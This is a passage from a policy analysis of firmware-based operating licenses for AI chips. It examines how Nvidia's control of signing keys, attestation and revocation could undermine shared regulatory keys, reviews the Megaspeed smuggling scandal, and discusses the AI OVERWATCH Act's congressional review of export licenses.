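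When such a chip starts up, its root of trust checks that the firmware carries the chipmaker's signature. The firmware then checks each operating license against the regulator's public key. If the chipmaker signs a version of the firmware that skips the license check, the root of trust accepts it as genuine and the chip runs without a license. The chipmaker can do this without stealing the regulator's key or forging its signature.

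The regulator's key therefore limits the chip's owner, a distributor or a thief, none of whom can sign firmware, but not the chipmaker or anyone who can order, bribe or rob the chipmaker. The chipmaker can also add restrictions no regulator wanted. O'Gara and colleagues note that companies could use the same mechanisms to enforce their own terms of service, for example against customers who train AI on cheaper gaming chips.

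Engineers designed today's protections mainly to guard against the chip's owner. The software company Red Hat (2026) describes Nvidia's root of trust as a check that the owner hasn't tampered with the firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines the H100's confidential computing mode, which keeps a cloud company from reading its customers' data. The mode has to resist attackers who may control the server and its operating system, intercept traffic between processors, try to replace the chip's firmware, or pull the chip out of the machine, but Nvidia isn't counted among those attackers. That is reasonable for buyers who already trust Nvidia, but a regulator may not trust it.

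This limits how much sharing a key can reduce the risk of misuse. Suppose the chipmaker has the same 5% chance of compromise as each of the five states. The chance of misuse through a 3-of-5 key alone is about 0.12%, but the chance of misuse through either the key or the firmware is 1 − (0.9988 × 0.95), or about 5.1%. With a single regulator's key, the combined chance is 9.75%. Sharing the key still roughly halves the risk, but adding more states cannot bring it below 5%.

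Attestation can detect altered firmware when the firmware's measurement isn't on the verifier's list of reference values. The chipmaker normally supplies that list. If it adds the altered version's measurement, even an independent verifier that makes no mistakes will certify the altered firmware.

### Who runs Nvidia's attestation system

Each H100 gets a device identity key during manufacture, stored in fuses that nobody can rewrite. Gu and colleagues traced the chain of certificates that authenticates this key. The chain runs through an Nvidia provisioning authority and a certificate for the chip model to Nvidia's root certificate. The chip derives a second key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and uses that second key to sign its attestation reports.

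Nvidia describes a hierarchy for the switches that connect its chips, with an intermediate authority at its headquarters and provisioning authorities for the manufacturing sites. If the company organizes its AI chips the same way, staff at one site could give a valid identity to a device that isn't a real chip.

Nvidia also decides what counts as good firmware. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to its reference value service, the company generates the values for judging firmware in the same process that builds its driver and the chip's start-up firmware. It then signs the values and keeps them in a central repository.

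Nvidia also controls revocation, the withdrawal of a certificate before it expires. Its *API Documentation* describes a service that reports in real time whether a device's identity certificate is still valid. Verifiers run a similar check on the certificates behind the reference values. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that if one of these has been revoked, customers can no longer use that driver or firmware version and must switch to another. If operating licenses depended on these checks, Nvidia could stop renewals for every chip running a particular version by revoking the certificate behind that version's reference values.

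Finally, Nvidia runs a verifier, the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which compares a chip's evidence with the reference values and returns a signed result. Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service says it runs inside a protected enclave that can itself attest. This could reassure an outsider that nobody had tampered with the verifier's software, but the software would still compare Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's own reference values. In RFC 9334's terms, Nvidia is the endorser, the reference value provider and usually the verifier.

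### Outside verifiers still depend on Nvidia

Intel sells an attestation service called Trust Authority, which covers both Intel processors and Nvidia's AI chips. Intel checks the evidence from its processor and forwards the evidence from the AI chip to Nvidia's service, NRAS. Each service therefore judges its own company's hardware, though Intel (2026) calls them "two independent verifiers". Intel then checks the certificate on Nvidia's answer and copies the answer into its own signed result. Intel's published sample lists NRAS as the issuer of the findings about the AI chips. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel issues no result.

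Intel also offers a local verifier, which makes the comparison itself and so avoids waiting for NRAS. But it still gets all its reference values and certificate statuses from Nvidia.

Other products work similarly. In a setup that Nvidia documents, Trustee, an outside verifier that customers can run themselves, sends the chip's evidence to NRAS. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, part of a reference design that uses software from the security company Fortanix, calls for either a connection to Nvidia's server for verification data or a local copy of that data. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a tool that makes the comparison on the customer's own machine but still uses Nvidia's reference values and revocation service.

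Trust Outpost, the most self-sufficient option, stores Nvidia's reference values and revocation data on the customer's premises. It suits data centers cut off from the internet, though access requires an agreement with Nvidia, according to the company's *Customer-Managed Attestation*. A stored copy protects the customer against an outage at Nvidia, but a regulator is still exposed to any bad entry that Nvidia signed before the copy was made.

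A regulator could do somewhat better by saving the current list of reference values that Nvidia already publishes and refusing any new entry until the regulator's own engineers had reviewed the firmware behind it. This would stop Nvidia from quietly approving an altered version later, but it wouldn't reveal what the versions already on the list do.

It is very difficult to find out from the outside what a chip's firmware does. Gu and colleagues, who work at IBM Research and Ohio State University, had to infer what the H100's security processors do by intercepting messages between them and Nvidia's software. They couldn't be certain which processor produces the attestation report, because an Nvidia talk attributed the job to one and the company's patents to another. They also scanned a block of about 4.2 million control addresses with the chip's protections switched on. Nearly all returned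 zeros, but 1,042 returned other values, and no public document explains what each of them is for. A regulator would need much better access than these researchers had before it could approve firmware with any confidence.

### The smallest group that could defeat the split

The table below lists six things that one party may still control after lawmakers divide the signing keys. It assumes the license check, the clock and the regulator's public key are all in firmware that only the chipmaker signs. The groups are inferences from Nvidia's documentation and published root-of-trust designs.

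| Point of control | How its holder could defeat the split | Smallest group able to do it | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity keys | Certify a device that isn't a real chip, and let it answer for one | Staff at one provisioning site | More certificates than chips in the factory's production records |
| Firmware signing | Release firmware without the license check | The chipmaker's firmware signers | An unfamiliar measurement in a chip's report |
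| Reference values | List altered firmware as good | The firmware signers and the people who publish the list, who may be the same people | A listed version that matches no public release |
| Revocation lists | Revoke a lawful chip, or leave a stolen identity valid | The revocation staff alone for a lawful chip; those staff and the thief for a stolen identity | Complaints from the customer in the first case, possibly nothing in the second |
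| Clock | Make an expired license look current | The firmware signers, or the chip's owner if the chip takes the time from its server | A chip whose time differs from the auditor's |
| The regulator's public key | Replace it with a key that somebody else controls | The chipmaker's firmware signers | Working chips with no entries in the regulator's license log |

The chipmaker or a few of its employees could defeat the division of control at nearly every point. The company could require several employees to approve each firmware release, which would stop a single dishonest employee. But the approvers all work for the same management, so this requirement wouldn't stop the company itself from deciding to defeat the division of control.

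A clock matters only if licenses expire on a date. Petrie's chip lock counts operations instead, with a counter built into the circuits so that a firmware update can't reset it. Some proposals would enforce limits with the performance counters already in Nvidia's chips. Ansari considers this the weakest approach against a determined adversary, because firmware can reach those counters and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

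The regulator's public key is harder to protect, because it may need to be replaced if the private key is stolen or another agency takes over. In OpenTitan, an open design for a root of trust, either the chip's creator or its current owner must endorse a new owner's keys, according to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*. If a regulator took the owner's place under that rule, the chipmaker could install a different regulator's key without the old regulator's consent. Requiring both endorsements would prevent this, but then a regulator that lost its private key couldn't approve the replacement.

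### A key in the circuits

Petrie's chip lock is the most direct way to fix the license check, because it builds both the regulator's public key and the signature check into the hardware. Firmware only carries nonces out of the chip and licenses back in, so altered firmware could fail to deliver a license but couldn't forge one. Petrie treats everything outside the lock as untrusted, and suggests that a small processor like those already on Nvidia's chips could carry the nonces and licenses.

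This removes the license check, the clock and the public key from the firmware signers' control. But the chipmaker still designs the circuits and could leave a route through the chip that avoids the security blocks. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to confirm that every path for data and computation passes through several of these blocks.

A fixed key also does not protect attestation. The chip's identity, location and firmware measurements would still depend on the chipmaker's keys and code, so a regulator might unknowingly sign a license for a chip that had moved to another country. Because nobody can change a wired-in key, Petrie suggests using a different one for each batch of chips, so that one key theft affects only one batch. Chips that customers already own would need other remedies.

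Petrie would check that the factory built the audited design by taking apart a sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. The photographs wouldn't show what firmware the chipmaker will sign later. Examiners would also need the layout for comparison, and it comes from the chipmaker, so imaging is only useful after an independent audit of that layout. If every chip had the same alteration, one chip might be enough, provided the examiners recognized the alteration among 80 billion transistors. If the factory altered only 1% of the chips, the examiners would have to destroy about 300, worth roughly $8 million at the H200's price, for a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If it altered 0.1%, they would have to destroy about 3,000, worth roughly $81 million.

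### Firmware that needs two signatures

For chips that keep the license check in firmware, the best remedy is a root of trust that rejects updates unless two parties have signed them. Caliptra, an open root of trust that companies can build into data center chips, is a precedent. According to the specification from the CHIPS Alliance, the open-source hardware group that publishes Caliptra, the firmware format has a signature from the manufacturer and a separate key for the chip's owner, and fuses in the chip hold fingerprints of both parties' keys. If a regulator or an auditor held a key like the owner's, the chipmaker could no longer replace the license check on its own.

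The value of the second signature depends on how well the signer reviews the firmware. Someone who signs whatever the chipmaker sends only adds a delay. The review would also have to cover all the firmware that could affect the license check. Gu and colleagues describe three security-related processors on Nvidia's chips, so requiring two signatures for only one processor's firmware might leave another able to interfere with the check.

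Requiring two signatures also slows urgent security fixes and lets the second signer stop chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could block its chip unless the owner regularly installed a firmware update, perhaps every three months. If each update needed two signatures, a reviewer who refused to sign could shut down every such chip within about three months. Letting chips keep running the previous version would avoid this, but might leave a known flaw in place.

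### Open code and public logs

The second signer's review would be much easier with open code and reproducible builds. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code gets a bit-for-bit identical file. An auditor could then read the code, compile it and compute the reference values without having to trust the chipmaker. The flexHEG proposals require open designs for similar reasons. If Nvidia didn't want to publish its code, it could let accredited auditors compile it in a controlled room, although outsiders would have to trust those auditors.

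Companies already pay for independent reviews of this kind. The security firm NCC Group assessed Caliptra for Microsoft in August and September 2023 (NCC Group, 2023). It did so under a review program of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data center hardware. But Caliptra is a small component with published code, while most of the software behind Nvidia's confidential computing is closed. Reviewers can also miss a weakness that somebody has disguised as an ordinary mistake.

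The chipmaker could also sign a special version for one customer, and a public log would help with that. Every release would go into a log that anyone could read and nobody could edit, and verifiers would reject firmware that wasn't in it. The chipmaker would then have to show a special version to everybody or have it rejected. Nvidia's existing service provides part of this by letting people download reference values, as a wiki page of the IETF's attestation working group shows. But Nvidia runs that service and could change an entry or give different people different answers. An independent log would need other organizations to keep copies and compare them. Even then, the log would prove only that a version exists and when it appeared, and somebody would still have to examine what it does.

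### Identities that others can vouch for

None of this prevents the chipmaker from giving a device a false identity. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, with contributors from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Broadcom, would let another party issue its own certificate for a chip. A regulator could inspect and certify chips as they left the factory, and its verifier would then accept only chips with that certificate. A thief who later stole Nvidia's certificate keys couldn't add false chips to the regulator's fleet.

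In the draft's second use for such certificates, the regulator could certify a key that the chip derives partly from its firmware. If the chipmaker changed that firmware, the key would change and no longer match the regulator's certificate. The regulator could therefore check firmware without relying on Nvidia's list of reference values, though only for the layers that contribute to the key.

According to the draft, the regulator would have to trust the vendor's certificate when issuing its own, unless it had another way to tell that a chip was genuine. Several parts of the document are still marked as unfinished. Some of Nvidia's current products also don't allow the arrangement. In documentation updated in March, Nvidia (2026) says that it doesn't support other parties' attestation certificates on its external roots of trust, which are separate security chips that help to check a device's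 firmware.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes identifying a chip without a vendor key, by measuring small differences in its memory timing. Cloud customers can use the method without special access, and it can help expose false claims about a machine's location. But identifying a chip doesn't show whether its firmware still checks licenses.

A regulator that has to start with existing chips should therefore keep its own list of approved firmware, require an independent log and have auditors build the reference values themselves. For new chips, it should add a key in the circuits, because that is the only one of these remedies that still works after the chipmaker has signed bad firmware.

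### When punishment is enough

Defenders of simpler arrangements can reply that no chipmaker would dare to remove the license check. A company that did so would risk prosecution and could lose its export licenses and its customers' trust. In a related argument about security standards, Ansari says that hardware for governance should make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, but needn't make it impossible.

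The reply is strong for a release that unlocked every chip, because thousands of customers would install it and some would notice or tell somebody. It is weaker for a special version sent to one customer. Suppose Nvidia signed one for the data center with 10,000 chips from the earlier example. Those chips would either keep responding to the auditor and report an unfamiliar measurement, or stop responding, in which case the auditor would find 10,000 chips missing. Either sign would appear within about a week, because that example's policy requires a response every week.

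However, the auditor would notice the unfamiliar measurement only if it had its own list. If it relied on Nvidia's, and Nvidia had added the special version, the chips would pass. The stolen chips in the earlier example had at most 30 days of full use left, but these chips would keep running even after the auditor reported the problem, because they would no longer need licenses. To stop them, the government would have to send inspectors or go to court, which is practical for a known domestic data center but not for a hidden one in Shenzhen.

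Large buyers of data center equipment can enforce contracts and withhold a great deal of money from suppliers, but they don't rely on these penalties alone. An Open Compute Project paper on secure firmware concludes that cloud companies can't depend only on purchasing agreements or attestation to ensure that products are sound. It calls for technical protections from design through to operation.

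Punishment is most convincing when the chipmaker is within the regulator's jurisdiction, someone other than the chipmaker keeps the records that would expose a violation, and a few weeks of forbidden computing would do only tolerable harm. Ordinary domestic licensing can meet all three conditions. But the threat of a fine does not deter someone who has stolen the firmware key, and it may not deter a company that is following its own government's secret orders.

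That last case is the hardest for an international agreement. If the US government told Nvidia to unlock the chips in American data centers, the government that could prosecute Nvidia would have given the order. The Chinese government could ban Nvidia's products or fine its Chinese business, but neither would stop the American chips. To rely on the agreement, China would therefore need either a lock that Nvidia can't change by itself or its own equipment on the cables.

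## Whether the parties are independent in practice

If a government secretly orders its chipmaker to remove the license check, the two are no longer independent. Parties can also lose their independence without an order, because they profit from the same sales or because one knows only what the other tells it. No protocol can detect either problem, since the signatures are all valid and the messages arrive on time.

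The fullest evidence comes from a scandal that broke in November 2026 over one of Nvidia's customers. Much of it comes from unnamed officials, closed interviews and people defending themselves, so it matters who said what.

### The seller and its customer

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing, grew out of a Chinese gaming and cloud business in 2023. The New York Times found that it committed in 2024 to buying about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips over the next year, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Senator Elizabeth Warren later put its total purchases at more than $4.5 billion, according to the Slovak broadcaster STVR's *Šéf Nvidie vypovedal pred americkým senátom takmer tri hodiny* (2026).

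The chips went to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. Renting them to Chinese companies over the internet wasn't necessarily illegal, but shipping them to China without an export license would have been. American officials visited the data center of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in September 2024, according to 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國*, a Taiwanese report on the same Times investigation. Some chips were still in their boxes, and the officials suspected these might be on their way to China but had no conclusive evidence.

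In a joint statement on November 16, 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments gave their own chronology, which a law firm summarizes in The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025, Commerce agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges and gave no reason for Nvidia's decision.

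At the Senate hearing on December 3, Huang said Nvidia had grown concerned during inspections of Megaspeed's data centers because Megaspeed apparently "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Unopened boxes don't prove smuggling, since a customer may be waiting for electricity or floor space. But Nvidia, which had sold the chips, was also the company judging what the boxes meant.

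It isn't clear when Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed stopped. Nvidia says it cut off all sales and shipments in June 2025. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told House investigators that he directed the company to block sales in October, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), the Republican majority's summary of a closed session. A blog post, Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), relays a Bloomberg finding that conflicts with both dates. Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records for November 2025 that showed at least 17,544 more GB300 processors, worth roughly $787 million, going to Megaspeed. Server manufacturers that distribute Nvidia's products in Southeast Asia could explain part of the discrepancy, because Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told them about the sales block.

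Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, on November 23, 2026. That was 17 months after Nvidia's own listing, if the June date is right. Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* reports that the bureau cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. The listing is not a finding that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls. Later that week, Bloomberg traced restricted Nvidia processors to data centers in Shanghai but had no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted them, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026).

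Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's purchases because Commerce left out a designation that extends the blacklist to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made.

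In his testimony, Huang conceded that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. On Megaspeed, he said only that Nvidia's investigations at the time supported his November 2025 statement to Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion". Warren accused him of lying to the public and investors, and he replied that his statements were truthful, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

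According to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Huang also had an undisclosed relationship with a Megaspeed executive. That was a conflict of interest whether or not it changed any decision. A ban on financial interests, like the one for laboratories that test H200s, would not by itself cover such a conflict, so rules for auditors should also address personal ties.

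On the main point, Nvidia's defenders can fairly reply that, by the official chronology, the company stopped selling to a very large customer long before the government blacklisted it. Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on export controls. These changes address a real weakness. The Standard's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job, contradicts CEO on* (2026) reports Representative Gregory Meeks as saying that Nvidia plainly "had no real person in charge" of export compliance, because Huang had named Teter as that person and Teter had said it wasn't really him.

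But the new officers still work for the seller, and a commercial interest can affect their judgment even if nobody lies. Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have seen being unable to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. In the earlier example of a 30-day renewal, 21 missing chips out of 10,000 were enough to shorten every license in the data center. A regulator can set that threshold in advance, whereas a seller deciding case by case will be tempted to wait for more evidence.

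### What the regulator can find out for itself

Bill Foster, the Democrat who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the bill's location requirements. He recalled that they said yes without hesitation but never put anything in writing. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, so the claim rests on Foster's account.

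The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, was still arguing publicly in March 2026 that the requirements might not be feasible. Former congressional staffers told Semafor that in 2025 Nvidia said the tracking would need entirely new technology and would still be easy to fool. According to Freedom Bunker, one of them said the committee had spent six months correcting what Nvidia told other offices.

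All these statements could have been sincere. An engineer may say that a chip can report its location, and a lobbyist may say that the report would not withstand a determined smuggler. But lawmakers had no quick way to tell whether Nvidia was describing a technical limit or a commercial preference. Outside experts eventually helped. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded in September 2026 that timed signals from the chips were also the cheapest of the bill's options, according to Infobae.

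Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require operating licenses for advanced chips. Congress would then need answers about key storage, firmware and the effects of an outage, all of which Nvidia understands better than anyone in government.

The export control bureau would also have little staff time for checking chips by hand. The Congressional Budget Office expected ten new employees under the Chip Security Act. If one of them spent five minutes on each of the 17,544 processors in the Malaysian trade records, checking that single month's imports would take about nine months of working days. Automated checks can avoid this, but the bureau still needs to know which chips to check.

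Knowing which chips to look for depends heavily on the seller. Bloomberg reported that the Megaspeed sales Nvidia disclosed to the government were about 50,000 chips short, according to Freedom Bunker. Indirect sales through server makers might account for some of the gap, and a shortfall doesn't show that anyone hid anything. But 50,000 chips would fill five data centers the size of the one in the renewal example, and an auditor working from the disclosed list would never have looked for them.

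Reporters found some of what was missing without asking Nvidia. To trace the processors in Shanghai, Bloomberg used financial filings in which a Chinese company had pledged a rack of GB300s as collateral for a $14 million loan. It then used a public warranty database to link the rack's serial number to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. Gigabyte says it complies with the law, and it was still unclear whether the equipment had American authorization. A regulator could routinely search customs records, loan filings and warranty databases. These searches would find only some diverted chips, usually months late, but they would let the regulator check the seller's list against records the seller didn't write.

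Dependence also affects how the rules get written. In early 2026 the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, sent Teter proposed security conditions for H200 sales to China. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter shared them with Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies, collected their edits and, at Kessler's request, presented their position on a call between government agencies. Semafor reported that Nvidia also wanted to raise the threshold for vetting buyers from a few thousand chips to tens of thousands.

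The bureau replied that agencies routinely work with companies on license conditions, which often change in response to legitimate business concerns, and that four departments approve the final versions. Consulting companies is reasonable up to a point, because a condition that no buyer can meet effectively bans sales. But the H200 rule was exempt from public comment, so independent engineers and rival chipmakers had no right to see the draft, while Nvidia could tell the government what was wrong with it.

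The most serious allegation is that bureau staff could no longer question Nvidia freely. In late summer 2025, Teter called Kessler about the Megaspeed investigation. In the following weeks, staff had to send all requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. The article leaves open whether Teter asked Kessler for anything specific. The bureau says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book", and Nvidia says it contacted officials to provide information and help stop illegal shipments.

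The staff's conduct supports the bureau to some extent. When Teter approached staff directly, one employee declined to meet him, and Kessler told them to keep handling the case by the book. By Teter's own account, enforcement officials told him that sharing information about an open investigation would be "highly unusual". The staff's professional habits proved more reliable than the chain of command above them. If the allegation is true, investigators needed one official's approval to go to the company that had the sales records.

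### One government above all the parties

Suppose the bureau signs the policy, Nvidia issues the licenses and an American laboratory checks the chips. All three are subject to American law, and the executive branch can put pressure on each of them without changing that law. In the earlier arithmetic, even a 1% chance of such joint coercion removed most of the benefit of a 3-of-5 key.

Huang's return to Nvidia shows how quickly informal pressure might work. He resigned in November 2026, and on November 17 the board's chairman said the directors didn't intend to bring him back. On November 22 they voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*. Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* quotes President Trump as saying afterwards that the board "decided to do what we wanted them to do". Vice President JD Vance had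 also urged the board to reinstate Huang. Semafor reported that Trump joined the board's call, but Trump would say only that he was represented.

The directors said that Huang was the right person to lead the company and that his return was in the interests of shareholders and employees. Nvidia's shares rose more than 31% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not need White House pressure to agree. Still, the directors reversed their decision within five days, after lobbying by the country's two highest officials. Relying on the same board to refuse an improper request would be a considerable risk in a chip control system.

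The same administration was investigating the events around Huang's company. On the day Nvidia announced his return, Trump wrote that the Attorney General had confirmed the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, according to Outlook India's *'He's A National Treasure'*. The Justice Department had sent Nvidia subpoenas about possible smuggling, some in recent weeks, but a person familiar with the matter told NPR that investigators didn't regard the company as a target (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). Nvidia had also given $25 million to the White House ballroom. The donation doesn't prove influence, but most people judging a case wouldn't accept one from a party to it.

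The regulator isn't separate from the White House either. The bureau said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. In Semafor's account, the president's wishes also reached the regulators through the company they were regulating. Semafor reported that in January Teter told the officials negotiating the H200 conditions that he had been in a meeting with Trump, adding, "He wants this to go fast."

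One good reply is that elected leaders are supposed to direct agencies, and a regulator that ignored them would be hard to hold responsible. Another is that the parts of the government didn't act together. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed within hours of Huang's reinstatement, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained about the delay. Members of both parties in Congress opened investigations. This rivalry within government is real protection, but it came after newspapers had reported the scandal, and an order that stayed secret would not have provoked the same reaction.

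The government receives 25% of the price of H200 chips sold to China, so it has a financial interest in granting the licenses. Refusing an order for 10,000 chips would cost it about $67.5 million. At the hearing, Senator John Kennedy put Nvidia's margin on the chips it sold to Megaspeed at 75%. If the H200 has the same margin, Nvidia would earn $202.5 million on the order before the government's share and $135 million after it, so the government would have half as much at stake as the company it is supposed to restrain.

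Defenders of the share can say that the amounts are small for a government. If China had received all two million H200s its companies had ordered by January 2026, the share would have been about $13.5 billion, or 1.2% of the House's $1.15 trillion defense bill. No official keeps any of the money, and governments have long taxed alcohol and tobacco while regulating both. A president is unlikely to give up a military advantage for that sum. The money is more likely to matter in small decisions, such as whether to delay a large order while someone visits a doubtful buyer's address. A fixed application fee, which the exporter pays whether or not it gets the license, would raise money without giving the government a financial reason to approve the license.

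### Which remedy fits which failure

Four remedies could make the parties more independent, but they address different problems.

| Remedy | The seller profits from lax checks | The regulator depends on the company's facts | One government can direct everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors paid from a levy | Strong | Some help, if auditors can visit sites and demand records | None: the government controls the levy |
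| Rotating auditors | Strong against personal ties | Little, and newcomers may know less | None |
| Evidence to two verifiers at once | Some help: the seller can't hold back bad results | Strong, if their records come from different sources | None, if both are in one country |
| A foreign co-signer | Little | Some help, from a second government's records | Strong, if the co-signer can afford to refuse |

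The levy on chip sales described earlier should cover chips that stay in the United States as well as exports. If it applied only to licensed exports, the auditors' budget would shrink whenever the regulator refused a sale, which would recreate the problem with the 25% share.

Rotating auditors limits how long a compromised one can do damage. Suppose one auditor in ten would overlook missing chips for a particular customer. If the customer keeps the same auditor for five years, it has a 10% chance of escaping detection the whole time. If an auditor is assigned at random each year, the chance that the first two would both overlook the chips is 1%. The drawback is that each new auditor has to learn how the data centers work, though customers could make this easier by keeping records in a standard format.

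Sending evidence to two verifiers at once would have been the most useful remedy in the Megaspeed case. Each chip would send the same signed reply to the bureau's verifier and to a second one, perhaps under an inspector general who reports to Congress. An official who restricted the bureau's questions could not prevent the second office from seeing that chips had stopped replying. If Nvidia and the server makers also each sent their sales records directly to both offices, a gap of 50,000 chips should show up as a mismatch between the records. At least one of the two verifiers should also compile its own reference values.

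Only a foreign co-signer protects against orders from a single government. Singapore's part in the case suggests how a second government can help. According to The Business Times, its police questioned a Megaspeed executive in 2025 and restricted her travel without the bureau's involvement, so the US government could not have ended that inquiry simply by ordering its own staff to stop. A co-signer with a key could refuse to approve a change to the policy or a firmware release that removed the license check, but it should have no role in routine renewals.

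The co-signer must also be able to withstand the consequences of refusing. The November 2026 rule requires export licenses for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, with an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. If Singapore were the co-signer, any request it refused would come from the American government, which decides whether Singapore's own companies get chips. Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, has more bargaining power, but it depends on American military support. China could refuse most easily, but the United States would accept it as a co-signer only for an agreement that covered China's chips too.

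## Whether lawmakers should review single export licenses

Congress could also oppose the White House without any foreign government's help. It writes the export control statutes but leaves decisions on individual licenses to the Commerce Department. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress 30 days to block a license before Commerce issued it.

### Who should decide a case

Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill in December 2025, as the administration prepared to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls the bill's procedure "the same oversight process used since 1976 for arms sales". It also argues that American firms shouldn't have to wait behind customers in hostile countries for scarce chips.

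Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that Laura Loomer, a conservative activist who opposes the bill, wrote that it "yanks control of advanced AI chip exports away from President Trump" and "hands veto power to Congress". David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post making a similar complaint. Mast called the criticism "NVIDIA's lobbying talking points" and told Sacks "I advise the opposite" on selling H200s to China.

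Loomer also warned that a Democratic House could "greenlight" sales to China. The bill wouldn't allow that, because Congress could only block a license that Commerce wanted to grant. Her complaint about the president's authority is more accurate, because a president negotiating with Beijing could no longer promise a shipment with certainty. That is a drawback for anyone who thinks chip sales are useful in bargaining.

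Industry objects that it could lose customers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears the same for chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

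The satellite comparison is better evidence against broad controls than against this review, which covers only sales to a few adversaries. Huawei's growth also came when the US government was already willing to license H200s, so American refusals can't be the only cause. But a Chinese cloud company planning a data center would have reason to avoid a supplier whose next license Congress might block.

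Neither camp is really defending the textbook division of labor, in which Congress sets the standards and officials apply them. Mast doesn't trust the officials, and many of his opponents don't want Congress to set stricter standards either.

### How the review would work

Under U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), the bill as Mast introduced it, a license would go through five steps:

1. A company applies to export a data center chip above certain performance limits to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The requirement also covers buyers elsewhere whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of those countries. Commerce can't issue a general license covering many sales at once.
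2. If Commerce wants to approve, it sends the application to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees, with the number of chips, the end user and the license conditions.
3. Commerce certifies that enforceable safeguards will keep the buyer from supporting its country's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking. It also certifies that American customers won't run short and that the sale won't reduce America's lead in total computing power. It must attach its analysis.
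4. Commerce waits 30 days, during which Congress can pass a joint resolution prohibiting the export.
5. If the resolution becomes law in time, Commerce can't issue the license. Otherwise it may.

Under the bill, the committees get notice but no vote of their own, although MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips* describes it as requiring both committees to approve each license.

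The bill would also cancel existing licenses for these buyers and ban new ones until 14 days after Commerce sent Congress a national security strategy. It sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration could finish it quickly if it wanted sales to resume or leave it unfinished if it opposed them.

In June 2026 Mast offered a revised text as an amendment to the House's defense bill. The main changes were these:

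| | Introduced bill, December 2025 | Defense-bill amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most powerful chips | Commerce may license them after review | Commerce must refuse every license |
| Waiting period | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 if Commerce files between July 10 and September 7 |
| Getting a vote in Congress | Special rules speed up the resolution | No special rules |
| License details a resolution may include | No limit | Only the chips' type and number, and the buyer |
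| Changing the performance limits | After 18 months, by majority vote of an interagency committee | After 24 months, by the same vote, with published notice and 30 days' consultation with Congress |

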